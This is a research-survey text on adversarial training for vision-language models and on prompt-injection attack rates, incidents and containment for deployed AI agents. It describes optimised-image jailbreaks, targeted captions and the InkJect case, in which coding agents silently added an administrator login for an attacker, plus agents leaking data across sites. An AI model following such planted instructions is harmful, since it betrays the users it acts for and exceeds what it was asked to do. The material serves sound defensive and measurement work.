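On the optimistic reading of this record, adversarial training works. It has cut the error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 by more than half, no later attack has reversed that gain, and the 2024 result on ImageNet came from the kind of large-scale data that multimodal models already use. Part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 comes from pictures that people can't label either. On this reading, multimodal models are less robust than they could be because few developers have paid for large-scale adversarial training.

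Pessimists point out that this test is easy. The pictures are small, there are ten possible labels, and the attacker may change each pixel value by only about 3%. After many years of work, the best network still fails on a quarter of the pictures under attack. The best available estimate is that perfect data and an enormous increase in compute would still leave errors on about 10% of them. If researchers can't solve this problem, pessimists have good reason to doubt that a model that takes in any picture and any question can be completely fixed.

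Both readings are consistent with the figures. Robust accuracy is an average over images, which is relevant if an attacker gets one attempt with an image they didn't choose, but many attackers can keep trying. If each of ten images had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 94% (1 − 0.75^10). Real attempts are rarely independent, but a defence that fails 25% of the time, or even 10%, fails far too often when one success is enough to steal a password or get past a model's refusal.

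Judging by this record, adversarial training of a multimodal model's image encoder should make faint noise considerably less effective, though it would reduce accuracy somewhat and take much more compute. Such attacks would probably still succeed too often for a product to rely on the model alone. Defences that take less compute and have near-perfect reported results will probably fail once somebody designs an attack for them.

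## Experiments in training multimodal models to resist attack

Adversarial training is the one defence for image classifiers that has kept improving and held up against new attacks, so researchers have tried it on vision-language models too. It works much better than it did in 2024, mainly because researchers now train some encoders on attacked web images from the start. Even so, the most robust version of LLaVA in these experiments lost about half of its captioning score under a strong white-box attack.

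### The training objective

Each training example for a vision-language model consists of an image x, a question or instruction p, and a correct answer y made of T tokens. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) use the objective

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x+\delta,\,p)\Big]$$

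P_θ is the probability the model gives each token of the correct answer, given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The loss is large when the correct answer is unlikely. For example, if the three tokens of "a red bus" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the loss is 1.83. If an attack lowers each probability to 0.1, the loss rises to 6.91. As in adversarial training for classifiers, the attacker tries to maximize this loss in the inner part of the formula, while the developer trains the model to minimize it in the outer part.

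The objective has no term for refusals or hidden instructions, so any protection against jailbreaks is a side effect. Each attack step also requires a forward and backward pass through the encoder and the language model, so training with three attack steps per image takes roughly four times as much computation as usual.

### Hardening CLIP and swapping it in

Earlier defences avoided most of this computation by training only CLIP's image encoder and putting it into a finished model. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, fine-tunes the encoder on ImageNet pictures that have been altered by attacks. The training moves the encoder's representation of each picture closer to that of the caption for its correct class and further from those of the captions for the other 999 classes.

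*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) describes two problems with TeCoA. First, TeCoA uses only those 1,000 captions, so it can badly distort how the encoder represents everything else. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which depends on a vector's direction but not its length. Training can therefore change the lengths arbitrarily, even though the rest of a vision-language model was trained on vectors with the original lengths.

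Their alternative, FARE, needs no captions or labels. It trains the new encoder φ so that its output for an attacked picture z stays close to the original CLIP's output for the clean picture x:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Because the attacker may also leave the picture unchanged, a loss of at most r² guarantees that the new encoder's vector for the clean picture is within r of the original encoder's vector, and that no attack within the budget can move the new vector by more than 2r. The first guarantee lets developers replace the encoder without retraining the projector or the language model.

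Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the picture's cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 2r divided by the length of the original vector. If r is a tenth of that length, the limit is 0.2, which is large for CLIP because a photograph and a simple matching caption usually have a similarity of only about 0.3. The guarantee is therefore useful only if r is much smaller. The loss also applies to CLIP's single vector rather than the patch vectors that LLaVA uses, so the protection might not carry over.

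The robustness partly carries over. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation of its original training. They then tested LLaVA-1.5 on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The table averages the four scores, although captioning and question answering use different scales.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
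|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE outperforms TeCoA mainly on clean images. The two are closer under attack, and on another model, OpenFlamingo, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 did slightly worse than the equivalent TeCoA encoder against attacks at 4/255. Sim-CLIP, a related method also from 2024, fine-tunes CLIP while keeping its outputs close to the original model's.

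### Training the encoder on attacked images from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspected that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to a small dataset, so they trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the web images and captions of DataComp-1B. At each step, they altered the images to match the wrong captions and trained the encoder to match them to the correct ones. Unlike closing the modality gap, this changes where the encoder places an attacked image.

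To save computation, the researchers started with images 112 pixels wide and two attack steps, then moved to 224 pixels with three steps and 336 pixels with four. They trained the text encoder beforehand on clean data and kept it fixed. Half of the captions were synthetic, to give the model more detailed descriptions to learn from.

The table shows how often each model chose the right label. ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects in unusual positions.

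| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

The difference is largest on ObjectNet, which suggests that the web-scale model learned something more general than how to defend ImageNet classes. But that model is also larger than the others and was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training from scratch.

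Wang and colleagues claim that their model loses little or no performance on clean inputs. But on ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs, it scored 46.1%, while OpenAI's CLIP scored 77.5%. Adversarial training may not have caused the gap, because an ordinary CLIP model trained on a different web collection scored only 46.5%.

### What LLaVA keeps under attack

Malik and colleagues tested this kind of encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used publicly available encoders from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, which were trained on attacked images and their captions at web scale. They trained LLaVA's projector and language model around each encoder, without requiring the encoder's outputs to resemble the original CLIP's. This training followed the usual two stages, first the projector alone and then both parts on questions and answers, which is called instruction tuning. For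 one version, they also attacked the images during instruction tuning, with a budget of 4/255 and three steps per image.

The evaluation used 500 random images from each of six datasets, two for captioning and four for question answering. Captions received a CIDEr score, which compares their wording with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The attacker had white-box access and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack ran for 100 steps against several correct answers in turn, then ran again with more precise arithmetic on the images where it had failed.

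| Encoder in LLaVA | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Web-scale adversarial pretraining | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

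Under attack, the captioning score of the model in the last row falls from 92.1 to 43.5 (47% of its clean score), and its question-answering accuracy falls from 49.4% to 30.2% (61% of its clean accuracy). It answers about 70% of the questions wrongly under attack, compared with about half without one. As with classifiers, a better attack could lower these figures. FARE's captioning score was 39.0 under a simpler version of the same attack, three times its score under the stronger version.

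Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Replacing the original CLIP with an encoder that had web-scale adversarial pretraining lowers captioning scores by 4.2 points on clean images and raises them by 40.5 on attacked ones. If every image counts equally, this raises the average score once about 10% of images are attacks, and the break-even point for questions is nearly the same. Adding adversarial instruction tuning lowers the clean captioning score by another 4.0 points and raises the attacked score by only 1.9, so it improves the average only if more than two-thirds of images are attacks. For questions, the break-even point is about 36%. A company that fears one damaging attack more than many small mistakes would accept a larger loss on clean images than these averages suggest.

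A larger encoder did at least as well without the extra step. With web-scale adversarial pretraining and ordinary instruction tuning, its captioning score averaged 100.0 on clean images, practically the same as the original CLIP's, and 44.2 under attack. This level of robustness in captioning therefore no longer requires a noticeable loss on clean images, but it does require a larger encoder.

### Which part of the training matters

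Malik and colleagues argue that FARE and Sim-CLIP can gain only limited robustness because they have to stay close to the original CLIP. Their experiments show that the gains are limited but don't establish why. Retraining all of LLaVA around FARE's encoder barely changed its captioning score under attack (13.6 compared with 13.0), so a poor fit between the encoder and the rest of LLaVA isn't the problem. The encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone didn't have to stay close to CLIP and did worse than FARE, although it was also smaller. Removing the constraint therefore isn't enough. To test whether the constraint matters, researchers would have to apply FARE's loss to web-scale data.

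The study also does not establish that learning from images and text together is the critical factor. All its web-scale encoders had learned from captions, and the encoder without captions had seen only ImageNet, so the difference could come from the captions or from the amount of data. Testing an encoder trained adversarially on a billion images without captions would separate the two explanations.

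The study does show that narrow fine-tuning after pretraining is harmful. Two larger encoders had the same type of web-scale pretraining as the smaller one, but were then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. Under attack, their captioning scores were 32.9 and 34.4, compared with 41.6 for the smaller encoder, which was not fine-tuned. They also lost much of their ability to read text in images. On TextVQA, which tests this ability, they scored 21% and 23% on clean images, while the encoder without fine-tuning scored 39% and the original CLIP 43%.

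Combining a robust encoder with the original CLIP didn't help either. A LLaVA with both was almost as accurate on clean images as one with CLIP alone, but hardly more robust, because an attack needs to work against only the weaker encoder. Under the simpler attack at 8/255, its average score over three datasets was 8.0, compared with 6.7 for CLIP alone and 43.5 for the robust encoder alone.

### Why training on an ordinary encoder fails

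Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA model with the original CLIP, and the model became worse both on clean inputs and under attack. On clean inputs, its captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under attack, both scores were zero. Wang and colleagues report that the same approach produced a "completely crashed model".

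The likely reason is that the encoder stayed frozen while the rest of the model trained. If an attacker can alter a photograph of a dog and one of a bus so that the encoder gives both the same vectors, the rest of the model has to describe them identically, so at least one description must be wrong. Longer training can't recover information the encoder has discarded. It can lower the loss only by making the language model rely less on the image and more on generally common answers, which also harms performance on clean pictures.

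A robust encoder's vectors for an attacked picture still contain most of the information about the picture, so the language model can learn to use that information. Malik and colleagues found that the vectors for clean and attacked pictures had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 after the projector in their robust model, compared with 0.53 in ordinary LLaVA.

Despite this failure, developers can still start from ordinary CLIP, as FARE does, and make it considerably more robust by changing the encoder itself. Malik and colleagues didn't report the effect of also updating the original encoder during adversarial instruction tuning. When they updated the robust encoder this way, the captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, perhaps because the comparatively brief tuning undid some of what the encoder had learned from far more data.

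### Chosen captions, transferred images and jailbreaks

A caption chosen by the attacker is often more dangerous than one that is merely wrong. Malik and colleagues ran a targeted attack for 10,000 steps on 25 pictures with three target captions, including a web address and a request to reset a password. It succeeded almost every time on LLaVA with the original CLIP. FARE partly resisted the attack when pixel changes were limited to 4/255, but the attack mostly succeeded at 8/255. *Robust CLIP* had claimed that such hidden attacks were "no longer possible" with its FARE encoder, which evidently holds only for the smaller changes it tested. The models with web-scale adversarial pretraining suppressed the attack at both limits. But even if all 75 attempts on such a model had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%.

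Changing the encoder also protects against attackers who have only the ordinary one. Images built on ordinary LLaVA cut its captioning score from 126.5 to 2.0, but lowered the FARE version's score only from 117.9 to 114.1. Images built on the FARE version lowered ordinary LLaVA's score to 44.9. All these models used the same language model, but sharing it did little to help attacks transfer. An attacker without access to a company's private robust encoder would therefore find public CLIP a poor substitute.

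For the jailbreak test, Malik and colleagues paired optimised images with about 1,200 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The largest budget allowed each pixel to change by up to 128/255, half the brightness range, which anyone would notice. The table shows how many answers an automatic classifier judged toxic.

| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
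| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Web-scale adversarial pretraining | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, the most robust model gave toxic answers to about 16% of the prompts and ordinary LLaVA to about 48%. The most robust model had not been trained against jailbreaks. At 128/255, FARE did worse than the original CLIP, so some of the protection from brief fine-tuning disappears when the attacker can make larger changes.

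The counts probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Every image within 16/255 of the original is also within 64/255, so a larger budget can't make the best attack weaker. Yet the count for the original CLIP fell from 573 to 503, which means the search at the larger budget missed stronger images. The table also has no count for unaltered images, so readers can't tell how many of the robust model's 196 toxic answers the attack caused.

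### Adding noise when the image arrives

Malik and colleagues also tested adding random noise to each image before the model processes it, a defence that needs no training. The noise raised ordinary LLaVA's performance under attack from almost zero to roughly the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. It works by disturbing the precise pattern that an optimised attack depends on. As the noise increased, the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked vectors rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

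In the basic test, the attacker did not know about the noise. The researchers then gave the attacker this knowledge and averaged the loss over several noisy copies:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta+\nu,\,p,\,y)\big]$$

Here ν is the random noise and L is the loss for the whole answer. An image that solves this problem works against most noise patterns. The defence still helped considerably. But Malik and colleagues state that it does not help against fully white-box attackers who adapt to it, and they recommend noise only as a practical measure against attackers with less knowledge.

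A convincing adaptive test would have to show that the scores stay high as the attacker averages over more noisy copies and takes more steps, until further effort makes no difference. It would also have to confirm that the attack succeeds when the budget is unlimited, and count repeated attempts, because each submission gets new noise. An image that works against 20% of noise patterns has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A camera that photographs a poster ten times gives the attacker those ten tries with no extra effort.

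Because the model processes only one noisy copy, this defence doesn't provide the certificates of randomised smoothing.

Changing the prompt did much less. Earlier work had found that adding a warning about possible tampering to the prompt made models more robust. Under the stronger attack, such warnings hardly helped ordinary LLaVA, though they gave the robust models a small additional benefit.

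### Does scale help without adversarial training?

Ordinary large-scale training has not made CLIP robust. OpenAI trained its model on 400 million image-text pairs, but it still had 0% accuracy on all six image datasets that Wang and colleagues attacked with perturbations of 4/255. With adversarial training, more data and larger encoders do seem to help, although researchers often changed both at once in these experiments.

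The evidence on complete models is thinner. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision against PGD attacks. Llama was less accurate without an attack but lost less accuracy under attack, especially with larger perturbations. Higher accuracy without an attack therefore doesn't guarantee greater robustness. But the two models differ in design and training as well as size, so the result doesn't show how size affects robustness. Testing that would require several sizes of the same model, trained on the same data and subjected to equally strong attacks.

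### Balancing several kinds of input

A model that also processes sound or video may be much weaker on one input than on the others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, developed a method called VARMAT to correct this. Let x_m be the features (internal vectors) for input m, such as the audio track. If the attacker may change them by a fraction λ of their length and gives input m a share w_m of the total budget, the loss rises by approximately

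$$\Delta L\approx\lambda\sum_m w_m\,\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|\,\|x_m\|$$

The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises when the features change. Suppose the product of gradient and feature length is 6 for video, 3 for text and 1 for audio. An attacker who divides the budget equally raises the loss by about 3.3λ, while one who concentrates it all on video raises the loss by 6λ. An average over equal attacks on all inputs would therefore underestimate the danger.

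VARMAT is adversarial training with an added penalty proportional to the sum of the gradients, so the most vulnerable input receives the most correction. The penalty leaves out feature length because the model could otherwise shrink its features to lower the penalty without becoming more robust. When Zhang and colleagues included feature length, the model kept 73% to 76% accuracy against attacks on the features but only 3% to 30% against attacks on the raw inputs.

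VARMAT was tested on a small model with three datasets and four existing methods of fast adversarial training. On a dataset for judging sentiment from video, text and audio, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 55.8% to 68.5% with one of these methods. The largest gain, from 35.8% to 58.0%, was on a dataset for recognising jokes. However, about half of that dataset's examples are jokes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50% under any attack.

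These attacks changed the features, while a real attacker changes the recording or the picture. Zhang and colleagues did one test on raw inputs, and VARMAT kept between 9.6% and 53.7% accuracy, depending on the training method. That test was harsher than a realistic attack because it allowed changes beyond what a real image or sound file can contain. Balancing the inputs is a sensible addition to adversarial training, but this evidence is too limited to predict how much it would help a large vision-language model.

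VARMAT's datasets include audio, but they involve classification rather than conversation. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in the most detailed of these experiments, is small compared with leading commercial systems. It is therefore still unclear how much robust training would help a voice assistant or a frontier model, and the added computation would cost far more for a model that large.

### Larger changes and printed words

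The main captioning and question-answering attacks by Malik and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps, though one transfer attack allowed 16. An encoder trained to withstand such changes learns to ignore small differences, which can be a disadvantage when only small differences carry the information it needs. The researchers also compared captions for mildly and severely degraded pictures, and the table shows how much of the captioning score each encoder lost between the mildest and the most severe level.

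| Type of degradation | Original CLIP | Web-scale adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy file compression | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| Random noise | 33.9% | 31.2% |
| Fog | 14.5% | 60.8% |
| Low contrast | 31.2% | 94.9% |

The robust encoder handles compression better but nearly fails on low-contrast pictures, perhaps because their details are about as faint as the changes it was trained to ignore. The paper's overall claim that robust encoders also handle common degradation better is true compared with FARE and Sim-CLIP, but not with the original CLIP. For a model that guides a vehicle or a robot, worse vision in fog could outweigh the protection against faint noise.

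The studies didn't test patches or stickers that an attacker can change without limit, or instructions printed in an image. Printed instructions will probably still reach the language model, because clearly printed words change pixels far more than the attacks used in training did, and TextVQA scores show that the robust encoders still recognise text. Adversarial training might help against text hidden in a colour only a few steps from the background, because such text changes pixels no more than those attacks did.

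One observation suggests even this protection may be limited. When Wang and colleagues attacked their robust version of LLaVA with an ordinary search for small pixel changes, the search itself produced typographic attacks, in which writing appeared in the picture. Training had made meaningless noise less effective, so the remaining way to mislead the model was to add words it could read.

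## Deployed systems: measured attack rates, incidents and containment

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a mouse pointer. It reads web pages, emails and screenshots that can contain text from strangers, so an instruction planted there could make it leak files or spend money. Developers therefore test their agents against this attack, which is called prompt injection. The newest models follow planted instructions much less often than their predecessors, but they still do so occasionally, and the lowest attack success rates depend on software that checks the model's inputs and outputs.

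### Success rates against Anthropic's agents

Developers publish these results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested coding agents, agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, and browser agents. The table compares Opus 5 with the earlier Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking (reasoning before they act). A scenario counts as broken if at least one attack succeeded.

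| Agent and safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, successful attempts | Opus 4.8, scenarios broken | Opus 5, successful attempts | Opus 5, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, none | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, detector | 200 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, none | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, detector | 200 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
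| Browser, none | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, detector and action filter | 10 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The detector checks what the agent's tools return, such as a web page or a file, and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. The action filter blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The product in the browser test always runs with at least the detector, so the row without safeguards gives results for the model alone rather than the product customers use.

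The share of attack attempts that succeeded fell about 13-fold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in coding and computer use, and 8- or 9-fold in the browser. The coding and computer-use attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. In the coding test, Shade had practised on earlier models, so an attacker able to practise on Opus 5 might have succeeded more often.

A model that resists injection in one type of agent may not resist it in another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 0.82% in computer use, but 29.7% in the browser. Extended thinking had no consistent effect. It lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

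The detector alone would have done little to stop a persistent attacker from hijacking Opus 4.8 in computer use. Fewer attempts succeeded with it, but 200 attempts still broke about as many scenarios as without it. The detector and action filter together did far better in the browser, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. But because the test covered only 129 scenarios, an equally strong attacker might still be able to break up to about 2% of such scenarios.

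Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two newer models in November.

### Image and text attacks counted together

None of the rates in the table separates instructions in images from instructions in text. The browser test combines attacks the agent saw in screenshots with attacks it read as page text. The computer-use test comes closest to testing images, because computer-use agents work mainly from screenshots.

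Opus 5 had almost the same attack rate in computer use as in coding, where an agent mostly reads text. This fits the modest standard for a fix, which is that attacks through images work no better than attacks through text. But the two tests used different scenarios, and Shade prepared for them differently. Also, with only 14 scenarios tested and one broken, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as a third.

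Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, seemed much more vulnerable to attack when operating a computer screen than when working in text. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on it in a restricted coding environment failed, while a single attack on its computer-use agent succeeded 17.8% of the time. For Opus 4.8 the two rates were about equal, partly because the coding rate had risen to 7%. That rise is more likely due to a harder test than a worse model, so the figures don't show whether computer use is still the weaker setting.

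Putting the same instruction into the same scenario twice, once as page text and once as a picture of that text, would show whether the image adds any risk. This comparison would take few resources to run. Tests with planted instructions don't measure the risk from optimised noise, which would need a separate test.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. In the company's own test of instructions hidden in third-party material, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI attributes this to adversarial training against GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful attacks. The training resembles adversarial training for image classifiers but uses hidden instructions instead of altered pixels.

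GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for that test, so the result may overstate how well Astra resists other attackers. An outside benchmark from Gray Swan uses attacks that people found in public competitions and measures how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. That rate fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement, compared with about eighteenfold on OpenAI's test.

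Anthropic reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark with the same number of attempts. This doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra, because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's system card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the choice of attacks alone can change the rate considerably.

Even the ranking of models depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's rates for three versions of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic gives Gray Swan rates for the same three:

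| Version | OpenAI's test, average per attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the most robust version in the first column and by far the least robust in the second. A low average can also hide a severe weakness. In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a message board whose posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the posts 52% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke such behaviour, as a determined attacker would.

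Google has published less. VentureBeat's comparison of developers' safety documents lists no prompt injection benchmark for the Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's results include Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the organisers had used that model to collect the attacks, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It also says that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Carbon.

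### Repeated attempts

Late in 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. The reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

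$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance to about 10%, but it is 63% again after 1,000 attempts.

Several tests measured both first and repeated attempts, so the formula can be checked against them. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

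| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Repetition helped the attacker every time, but less than the formula predicts. The formula assumes the same p in every scenario, whereas some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario i has success probability p_i and there are m scenarios, the average chance of at least one success is

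$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

where p̄ is the average of the p_i. An average of 1% could mean that every scenario fails 1% of the time, or that one scenario in 100 always fails and the others never do. After 100 attempts, the chance of a success is 63% in the first case and still 1% in the second.

The computer-use results for Opus 5 are close to the second case. The 0.54% rate comes from 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. If all 14 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each would have broken about nine of them. Instead, every attempt failed in 13 scenarios. In the other, 7.5% of attempts succeeded, and at that rate an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries.

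An attacker can also target many people with a single attempt. Anthropic points out that one instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 100,000 agents read the page and 0.2% follow the instruction, the attacker has hijacked 200 of them.

These rates may also be higher than attackers achieve in practice. The adaptive tests let the attacker optimise against the exact scenario and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product. Estimating that probability would require knowing how often agents encounter attacks and how good those attacks are.

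### An instruction in a code repository's image

In July 2026, DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced an attack on coding agents that it calls InkJect. The attacker places an image containing hidden instructions in a public code repository. When a developer asks an agent to build something using that repository, the agent processes the image as part of its normal work. The developer never uploads the image and may not know it exists.

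In one of DeepKeep's tests, the developer asked for a simple information page. Without telling the developer, the agent also added a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the website. DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. It disclosed the attack to OpenAI and Anthropic.

This account comes from a DeepKeep press release that also promotes the company's products. DeepKeep says success rates varied between models but gives no figures, so the attack could have worked nearly every time or only occasionally. Its claim that the problem has received almost no academic attention is exaggerated, because earlier studies examined instructions printed on medical images and surgical video.

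DeepKeep also claims that the models would have flagged and refused the same instruction in text. If so, images give attackers an advantage that does not show in the pooled rates in system cards, and these models fail the modest standard. The company also says that software for finding text in images missed instructions that the models could read. A developer who checks only transcribed text from images would then miss any instruction that the model can read but the transcription software cannot.

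### Browsers that let an agent cross between sites

Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading another's data. A malicious page therefore can't read the email a user has open in another tab. But an agent that works in the user's browser can read both the page and the email, because the user wants it to.

Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. The same-origin policy, which restricts one site from reading another's data, still applied to the websites themselves, but the attacker could bypass it through the agent. Darinor concludes that in the worst case the policy's protection is only as strong as the agent's resistance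 to prompt injection.

The result concerns injected pages in general. If an agent works from screenshots, an attacker could put the instruction in a picture on the page, among other places. The differences between the seven browsers suggest that how a company builds the product matters, whatever model it uses.

### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

After the Opus 5 results, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the problem might be solved for browser agents in Anthropic's own software. The same article notes that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Based on Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, Superalign, a minor security site, advises readers to assume that a patient attacker will eventually get an agent to follow a malicious instruction that looks legitimate in context. Google's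 *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* makes the narrower claim that prompt injection "cannot be solved by system prompts alone" (system prompts are the developer's standing instructions to the model).

These statements are compatible with the falling rates. Testing cannot prove that no malicious instruction will succeed, and an agent has to act on some of what it reads to be useful. But email fraud and software bugs are also "never fully solved," and companies manage them. The practical concern is serious damage from the attacks that still succeed, and that risk depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do.

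### Making the system safe while the model can still be fooled

Some developers and researchers accept that a model will sometimes obey a planted instruction, and design the surrounding software to limit the damage. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when an agent can both access private data and take actions for the user, because the attacker can then steal the data. An agent can't leak private files if it can't read them or can't send anything.

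Google describes several such limits for Gemini, using the example of a user asking why an electricity bill is so high. Gemini reads old bills, emails and the utility's website, any of which could contain a planted instruction. It works in an isolated virtual machine. Classifiers scan the material before Gemini plans its next step, and fixed rules restrict which links it can open or send information to. Other checks examine commands and scripts before they run. Another agent reviews proposed actions and is meant to require the user's confirmation before any that would have serious consequences. For some sensitive steps, the user takes over the browser.

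Google says it uses the fixed rules because "no detector catches every injection attempt". A rule that allows connections only to the utility's website doesn't interpret images, so an image can't change which addresses it allows. The rule can still fail if the attacker can receive data through the permitted site. Several of the other layers are models, and an attacker may be able to fool them too.

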